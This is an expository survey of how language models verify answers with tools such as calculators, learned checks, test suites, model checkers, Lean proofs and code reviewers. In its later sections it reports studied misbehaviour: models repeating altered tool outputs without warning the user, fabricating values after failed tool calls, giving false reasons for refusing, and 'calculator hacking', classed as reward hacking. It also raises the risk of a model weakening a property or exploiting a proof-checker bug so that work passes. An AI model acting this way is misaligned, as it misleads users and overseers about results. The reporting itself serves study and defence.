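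The researchers first trained the model on about 29,000 examples in which tool use had led to a right verdict. After this stage, only 76% of its tool-assisted verdicts were right. They then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Used a tool | Did not use a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

This raised the accuracy of tool-assisted verdicts to 90%, so one in ten was still wrong even with exact calculation available. The reward also favours calling a tool even when the comparison doesn't need one.

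The next table shows the share of right verdicts on three benchmarks and the average number of tokens per verdict.

| Model | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier, 4 billion parameters, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
| The same base model before this training | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 207 |
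| CoSineVerifier, 32 billion parameters, without tools | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 1 |

The small model with tools beat much larger ones, but the tools were not the only reason. The larger CoSineVerifier, which had no tools and gave its verdict immediately, scored within two points of the small model on VerifyBench-Hard, so much of the improvement may have come from training on difficult comparisons.

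A calculation can't settle every comparison. It can show that 0.333 differs from 1/3 by 0.1%, but not whether the question allowed that much rounding. CoSineVerifier also needs a reference answer, so it is mainly useful for grading and training models.

### Learning a set of checks from examples

Many tasks have no answer key when a model is in use, and writing programmatic checks by hand for each task takes a lot of work. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses language models to write these checks. It needs a collection of model answers already labelled right or wrong, and it searches for a small set of Python functions that together pass the right answers and fail the wrong ones. The functions can test, for example, an answer's structure, its consistency or what happens when its code runs.

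The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes several sets of checks.
2. The system runs each set on the labelled answers and chooses one to improve.
3. The model examines some of the chosen set's mistakes and diagnoses them. For example, a loophole may let wrong answers pass, or a requirement may be too strict.
4. The model writes up to three revised sets, and the system returns to step 2.

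After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set with the best F1 score, which here measures how well the set picks out right answers. To decide which set to improve next, it uses a broader score:

F1 + α × √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility

T is the total number of choices so far, and t is the number of times the system has chosen this set. The square root makes the system more likely to try sets it has rarely chosen, and the penalty for extra functions discourages long lists that fit only the labelled examples. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tune α, β and γ for each task.

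The table shows F1 scores before and after the search when GPT-5.4 wrote the checks. The search used answers from GPT-4.1, and the researchers then applied the same checks to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1's answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
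| ComplexFuncBench (choosing and calling software functions) | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 |

The largest gain on GPT-4.1's answers was 55 points, on ComplexFuncBench, but it disappeared when the answers came from Gemini. The final checks may have passed every Gemini answer, which would give a score of 49.7 if about a third of the answers were right. Checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro transferred much better on that benchmark, and their score on the same answers rose from 23.7 to 74.3.

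The scores for GPT-4.1 are probably inflated because they appear to come from the same labelled answers used to guide the search. The test with Gemini's answers used a different generator but the same benchmark problems, so it gives little evidence about performance on new problems.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let models use the learned checks as tools while answering questions, which raised accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. An answer that passes these checks has properties that separated right answers from wrong ones in the labelled collection. This is still statistical evidence, because wrong answers of a new kind may have those properties too.

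### Recomputed numbers and sampled identities

Some executable checks establish more than others. Recomputing a number establishes the least, because it shows only that an expression has a particular value. Draft B's division would pass this check.

A sampled identity covers more. A checker takes a formula that should hold for every value of x, puts in some values and compares the two sides. Suppose a draft claims that

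(x + 2)³ = x³ + 6x² + 6x + 8

Both sides equal 8 when x is 0, but they equal 27 and 21 when x is 1. One mismatch is enough to refute an identity, so the claim is false. A match at a single value, like the one at x = 0, may be a coincidence.

Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, can agree at no more than d values. If a checker tests a claimed identity of degree 10 at a whole number picked at random from a million possibilities, a false identity passes with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Agreement at 11 different values would prove the identity, provided the arithmetic is exact.

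For most formulas, passing a numerical check at sample values does not prove the formula correct. The claim that √(x²) = x is false for every negative number, but a checker that samples only positive values will never find the error. Close numerical agreement can also mislead. For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than 10⁻¹², but it is not a whole number.

A numerical match does not prove that a formula is correct. HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems, accepts some proposed formulas if their values match a high-precision reference number. Adamczewski and Bloom note that its creators regard the accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. The creators also use a language model to reject entries that just write out the reference number, which would pass the numerical test without explaining anything.

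### Test suites

Unit tests run a program on selected inputs and compare its behaviour with what the tests' author expected. Passing shows that the program behaves as expected on those inputs. Maintainers also care about the cases the tests leave out, and about whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgments of software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, and most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written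 ones.

METR treated that 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

A refusal did not always mean the code gave wrong results. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, though human developers usually do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

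The choice of tests also affects the result. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches could be wrong even if they passed all of a project's own tests. SWE-bench had run only the test files that developers changed in the original repair, which inflated the models' scores. Some patches were wrong because the problem description was vague, and the model made a different change from the one the developers wanted.

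A similar problem affects SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, experienced engineers reviewed tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. They judged that too little test coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, which meant a model could pass those tasks with an incomplete repair. A review that relied more on AI agents gave a figure of 4.1%.

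Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. On one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

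A failed test is only evidence about a draft, because the failure may come from a bug in the program, a fault in the test or a requirement that the generator had no way of knowing.

### Model checkers

A model checker tests whether a property holds in every possible behaviour of a simplified description of a system. The description, called a model, lists the system's possible states and the steps between them. The user states the property, such as "two trains never occupy the same section of track", and the checker explores every state the model can reach. If the property fails, the checker can usually return a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

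*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects Claude to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters. Claude wrote or edited models and properties for UPPAAL to check. In one of the paper's seven case studies, a model of a computer network, the schedule needed a gap to protect urgent messages from other traffic. A gap of 8 time units was enough, but a gap of 7 could cause a missed deadline, which happened in only 3 of 2,000 random simulations. At that rate, 100 random tests would miss the fault about 86% of the time, while an exhaustive search, which covers every behaviour of the model, found it in half a second.

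UPPAAL also corrected some of Claude's predictions. In the same study, Claude predicted that slightly inaccurate clocks would cause a missed deadline in 1 of 64 cases. Simulations gave a higher rate, and an exhaustive check found another failing case, so the correct rate was 2 in 64.

These results apply to the model and the property, either of which can be wrong. When Claude writes both, it can leave an important behaviour out of the model or choose a property that is too easy to satisfy. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model could weaken a property until it passes. One of their cases shows how changing the property can turn a failure into a pass, though they do not report that Claude weakened a property deceptively.

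The case concerned a conveyor belt that should push black boxes off and let red boxes reach the end. When a sensor detected a black box, a timer started, and a piston pushed the box off after 75 time units. But boxes could follow each other after only 10 units, so a second black box could reset the timer and let the first one go past the piston. UPPAAL confirmed the error, and Claude fixed it by giving each black box its own timer.

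The repaired model still failed a natural check, that every box is eventually sorted, because it allowed part of the system to stay idle indefinitely. It passed the weaker property used in the session, that every box is in the right place whenever the system can take no further step. This may be a reasonable way to express what the user wanted, but a belt on which boxes circled forever would also satisfy it, because that system could always take another step.

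The researchers confirmed that the intended final state was reachable, which rules out a model that can never sort the boxes. They also put the single timer back into the repaired model to check that the property failed, since a property that still passes in a deliberately broken model may not be a useful test.

An answer can also satisfy a property and still be useless. In another case, the user wanted a controller that kept a storm water pond as full as possible without letting it overflow. A controller that acted at random caused overflows about as rarely as the one UPPAAL had learned, so checking only for overflows would have rated the two about equally. But the random controller kept the water at an average of 0.22 metres, compared with 1.32 metres for the learned one.

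### Formal proofs

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases without simplifying the system to a limited set of states. In *Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a data compression library, to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the system then proved that the code was correct for every possible input.

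In Lean, the user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean converts the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier results and axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. This check works even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many to review by reading. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but those were only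 a sample.

The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their announcement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons for their confidence:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
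- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on university computers. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and an independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. Those theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

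The list of axioms matters because an extra axiom can make a false theorem provable. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean's editor show a bogus proof as checked, although the list of axioms included an extra one.

Kernels can contain bugs too. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Lean's developers still added more kernels in response, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

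They also produced con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. This proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but the software that compiles and runs the kernel could still contain bugs, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The developers therefore wrote another version in Rust and proved that it follows the same checking method. The guarantee also assumes that standard set theory is consistent. These risks are much smaller than the risk of relying on a reviewer to read 17 million lines.

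A failed attempt at a formal proof establishes much less than a successful one. A model may have a correct argument but be unable to express it in Lean, perhaps because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument needs. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have found correct arguments for some of the Erdős problems it failed to solve.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof checker's kernel cannot detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

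Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example of how a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formal version might cover all natural numbers instead. Lean would accept that version as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

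A mistake that makes a statement false does limited harm, because a false statement has no valid proof, and the failure to find one may lead someone to notice the error. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author accidentally restricts a theorem to natural numbers less than 0. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but the result has nothing to do with the original question.

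People had good reasons to trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared. Mathlib's statement is short, but it depends on a definition of the zeta function that readers also have to check. The statement excludes the point 1, for instance, where the ordinary zeta function has no value, so readers have to confirm that this does not leave out a case that matters.

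A submission can also keep the wording of a theorem but change the meaning of a term in it. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy. Language models had helped write 18 of the 68 trusted statements, so Bloom, a mathematician who curates the database of Erdős problems, read each of those 18 to check that it matched the original problem.

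Other formal results have had less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code alongside 290 of its mathematical results. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

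Checking the formal statement of a theorem can itself be a large task. The AI company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means. In a post about the proof, one writer reported that, as of mid-November 2026, they had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those lines carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked, since a mistake in such an intricate list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

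## When the tool's result is wrong, missing or misused

An executable check helps only if the tool returns a correct result and the model uses it properly. A model can accept a wrong result, invent a missing one, ignore a correct one, or offer a calculation where the task needs an argument. Most of the evidence comes from models that use tools to answer questions, but a reviewer that calls tools could fail in the same ways.

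### Accepting a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned. Web search supplied results for 418 factual questions. A sub-agent, a second model that handles part of a task, supplied summaries of papers and novels. A code executor ran programs for 300 arithmetic problems.

The main test used plausible errors. In the search results, a former German chancellor might replace the current one. In each summary, the researchers replaced one of the main claims with a false one. For arithmetic, they multiplied or divided every number the executor printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.2, a correct result of 37.5 would become 45, 31.25, −45 or −31.25.

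The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a model received the false content and repeated it in its final answer. A high rate isn't always a fault, because people use search to find facts that a model doesn't know. The override rate therefore counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
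|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models' mistakes are easiest to excuse in the search tests, because the researchers altered the results of every query, so a model that searched again found more support for the false answer. But the override rate stayed above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

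The arithmetic errors were easier to expose because the factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so a program that printed the number 1 would have revealed it. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided but gave the altered result on 60.2% of those it could solve. Muse Glimmer, which was about as accurate unaided, gave the altered result on only 4.7%.

Some models also repeated absurd results. They repeated 12.6% of unrelated values from search results, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, and 24.5% of executor outputs that were wrong by a factor of more than two.

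More capable models had the same weakness. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases. They switched to it on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly unaided.

Errors from several tools can combine. In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. Average accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results, and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

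### Noticing the error and reporting it anyway

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning traces of two Qwen models in the arithmetic runs where the final answer repeated the tool's altered output. In these traces, the models often wrote that something was wrong before they gave the false result.

| Model | Trace mentions a conflict | Trace contains the right value | Final answer warns the user |
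|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

These figures somewhat overstate how often the models had recognised the error. A remark about rounding or formatting could count as a conflict, and a trace counted as containing the right value even if the model did not endorse that value. Still, in most of these runs the user received a wrong number after the model had written down the right one. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or altered output included a warning, and one model, Muse Glimmer, wrote most of those warnings.

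How a wrong result reaches the model seems to affect whether the model repeats it. Six models repeated altered arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when the results came from the executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the same results appeared as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to greater trust in tools.

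The researchers then tried three additional instructions on the same six models. The table gives adoption rates for false results.

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

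Telling a model to compare results with its own knowledge helped most with search and summaries, but it also made the model reject good information, which lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the search results were correct. The instruction to verify left accuracy at 94.2%, so it is the safer default, although the model still accepted 70% of the false search results.

Reliability labels helped less. The models adopted the false search results 70.3% of the time when a label marked them as low reliability, 74.9% when it marked them as high, and 75.4% when there was no label. The researchers also tried four common training methods on three open models. The most consistent method lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points.

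### Inventing a result after a failed call

A tool can also return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a patient's latest blood test. The model had to call a tool, and every call failed. The main results cover only the 688 requests for which the tool was designed to supply the requested value.

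Suppose the balance comes back as "#Zx!!". An honest reply says that the service returned an unreadable value. The researchers counted two kinds of reply as dishonest:

- A fabrication presents a value without a warning, either by inventing a balance of $4,182.30 or by repeating "#Zx!!" as though it were the balance.
- An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as claiming that the model has no access to account balances.

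The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly when it was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row for a single failure type covers 86 requests.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
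| An outdated or expired record | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 14.1%. It was still 10.2% without the instruction to rely on the tool, so that instruction was not the main cause.

The status field probably explains only part of the difference between 0% and 45.3%. The error messages contained no value, while the redacted and unreadable replies had text where the value belonged. Dishonest answers were also rare when the tool's reply was cut off before the value, even though its status was "ok". A cleaner test would send the same unusable reply twice and change only the status. The 45.3% also combines invented values with repeated placeholders, and a user would probably notice a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" given as a balance.

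Even so, the results give good reason to change how tools report failure. Many tools return "ok" whenever the server responds, even if the response contains no usable value. A small program between the tool and the model could check that the necessary field exists, has the right type and is recent enough, and return an explicit error if any check fails. It should also distinguish a search that found no records from one that did not run, because "no unpaid invoices" may be the right answer. Sethi and colleagues propose converting silent failures into reported ones, but they have not tested the idea.

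The researchers tested instructions that required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and that listed the kinds of result that count as failures. This reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result reduced them only to 4.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to giving the model an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined, which are software packages for building tool-using systems, included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

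Other software can also check the status line. The reply was honest more than 99% of the time when the model wrote "FAILED", but the model fabricated an answer in almost half of the cases where it omitted the line. Every tool call in the experiment failed, so the experiment did not measure how often the model would write "FAILED" after receiving a good value. A developer would need to measure that false alarm rate before using the line to reject replies.

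### Offering a calculation in place of an argument

Even a tool that works perfectly can lead to a poor solution. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) introduces PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python code is helpful but not sufficient, and tests seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. The paper calls it tool-induced myopia when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

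To compare the reasoning, GPT-5 read the two versions of a solution and chose the one with fewer errors. The last column shows how often it chose the version written with code.

| Model | Right answers without code | Right answers with code | Version with code preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
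| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

Two other measures also worsened on average. The share of reference solution steps missing from the model's solution rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the average score from a model trained to grade individual steps fell from 76.7 to 71.1. Arithmetic mistakes became less common with code, but unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common.

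The trade-off was less general than the averages suggest. Two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, account for more than four-fifths of the gain in accuracy, and GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with code only for these two models. The reasoning measures cover only problems with correct final answers, so if code allowed a model to answer harder problems, some of the decline in those measures may reflect the added difficulty. A solution can also lack a step from the reference because it follows a different valid route, so a missing step isn't always a fault.

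The examples are clearer evidence than the averages. One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the set from 6 to 11 by algebra, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then ran a script that tried every pairing for starting numbers up to a limit, and the script also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave the three sets as its answer.

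The answer is right, but the search cannot rule out a solution beyond its limit. A short argument can. If the smallest number is n, no pair has a product larger than

(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20

The other two products add up to at least

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2

A solution therefore requires 2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0. So n is at most 6, and a script that tries the values from 1 to 6 completes the proof.

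To find out how common such gaps were, the researchers read 70 solutions with correct answers but poor reasoning scores. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions is probably lower, since this sample included only solutions whose reasoning had scored poorly.

When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results only as hints, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions to its ordinary solutions with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions raised accuracy slightly to 27.6%, and GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time. The average score for individual steps fell with both methods.

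### Ignoring a correct result

Some models make the opposite mistake and reject a tool's correct result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output. The model followed its own reasoning in more than half of these conflicts.

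In one case, the model had to find the smallest distance a from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9 and report a². The code returned 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. The point (4, −1) lies on the curve, and its squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17, so 18 can't be the minimum.

This failure, labelled "Tool Ignored", accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of the four models and four problem sets tested. A language model classified the errors, so the shares are approximate.

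This finding is compatible with the overreliance Yang and colleagues found. In their arithmetic test, the six models that received the additional instructions almost never rejected a correct output, and their accuracy with correct results was 99.8% even without those instructions. Those problems required a single operation, whereas on competition problems a model may have written a long argument for a different answer by the time the code returns its result. Neither set of models could reliably tell a good result from a bad one, but the models in the arithmetic test tended to accept wrong results, while those working on competition problems tended to reject correct ones.

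Xu and colleagues tried to correct this by measuring how confident the model was when it wrote the code. For each token of code, they took the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at that position. They then combined these probabilities into a geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise it inserts one telling the model to improve the code or reconsider its reasoning. This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. The largest gain was for ReTool-32B, from 61.7% to 69.2%. The confidence score appears to be somewhat informative, because accuracy was lower when the threshold was set so low that the model always trusted the result or so high that it always reconsidered.

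Confidence is still an indirect measure. A model can be confident in its code even when it has misread the question, and one doubtful choice in a long program may barely lower the overall confidence. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.5, the confidence is about 0.98, which is above the threshold. The experiments covered only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may not need the correction or benefit from it.

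### Using a tool for show

A tool call can also give a false impression of how a model produced its answer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-5.1 using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The paper does not identify what in the training rewarded this behaviour.

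The behaviour was rare but persisted in later models. In samples of ChatGPT conversations, an automatic grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 35.2 by GPT-5.4. The rate for a broader category, in which the model misstates a tool's output or invents a result and attributes it to a tool, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies. The grader could read the model's reasoning trace, which users and outside researchers usually cannot see in full.

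OpenAI also tested a way to forecast such rates before a release by having the new model write fresh replies to earlier conversations. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the rate in actual use. The researchers finalised this forecast after the model's release but before looking at the data from actual use. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live one. Tests outside live use may therefore badly underestimate some kinds of tool misuse.

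### Which failures a final-answer check would notice

A final-answer check compares the answer with a trusted value and does not cover how the model reached the answer. The table shows when the check would detect each failure and what other evidence could reveal it.

| Failure | Would a final-answer check notice? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong result | Yes, if the trusted value comes from an independent source | A test calculation with a known result |
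| Inventing a missing result | Yes, if someone can obtain the real value | The tool's log |
| Offering a calculation in place of an argument | No, if the answer is right | The written solution |
| Ignoring a correct result | Yes, if the answer is wrong | A mismatch between the answer and the tool's output |
| Using a browser as a calculator for show | No, if the arithmetic is right | The log of tool calls |

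Ordinary use often provides no trusted value to compare the answer with, and recomputing the answer with the same faulty tool would reproduce the error. A program could instead check whether the reported value appears in the tool's output. This check would flag the invented balance of $4,182.30 and the answer of 18, but it would pass every altered tool result that a model had copied correctly.

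## Reviewers that can open files and run code

A reviewer that sees only a draft can miss errors that depend on something outside it. Suppose a programmer changes a function to expect a time limit in milliseconds instead of seconds. The edited lines are correct, but another file still calls the function with 30, meaning seconds, so the program now gives up after 30 milliseconds. A reviewer that can search the project's files can find that call, and one that can run the program can see it fail.

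Software teams keep a project's files in a shared collection called a repository. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a pull request, where a diff shows the lines it would add or remove. If the team accepts the change, they merge it into the main version of the code.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. Most earlier automatic reviewers read only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. That is fast but doesn't show how a change affects the rest of the project. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code.

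People rated the comments that several versions of the reviewer made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Making the prompt stricter or more lenient usually means choosing between catching more problems and raising fewer false alarms, so the extra evidence seems to have made the reviewer better at telling good code from bad. GPT-5 received both abilities at once, so the test does not show which helped more. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

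Every comment takes up a developer's time, even if it is right. OpenAI therefore wanted comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If S is the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making when its probability of being correct is higher than

(V + F) / (S + F)

The table applies this rule to a comment that takes 5 minutes to check and wastes another 10 if it is wrong. The times are illustrative.

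| Reported problem | Time saved if the problem is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that would reach users | 300 minutes | 5% |
| An ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 21% |
| A small inefficiency | 10 minutes | 75% |
| A typo in a note to other programmers | 4 minutes | Never worth reporting |

The typo isn't worth reporting even when the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer than the correction saves. The rule also gives reviewers a reason to comment less as code improves, because their precision falls and fewer comments are likely enough to be correct to justify checking them.

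OpenAI let its reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Teams can change this balance with instructions in their repository.

A reviewer that scores code during training can be oversensitive, because its false alarms do not interrupt anyone and the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. It can also use extra information about what each task requires, while a reviewer for developers often has to infer what the author wanted from an incomplete description. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both jobs. A generator that learns to score well with an oversensitive reviewer may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later reviews less useful.

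### How well the reviewer handles model-written code

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These figures measure the reviewer's accuracy only roughly, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a real but minor bug. The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer makes more mistakes on it, or that authors respond differently to comments on code they did not write.

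Trębacz and colleagues also measured how the catch rate depends on the number of tokens the reviewer can use. They tested GPT-5.1-Codex on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Additional tokens mainly reduced false alarms.

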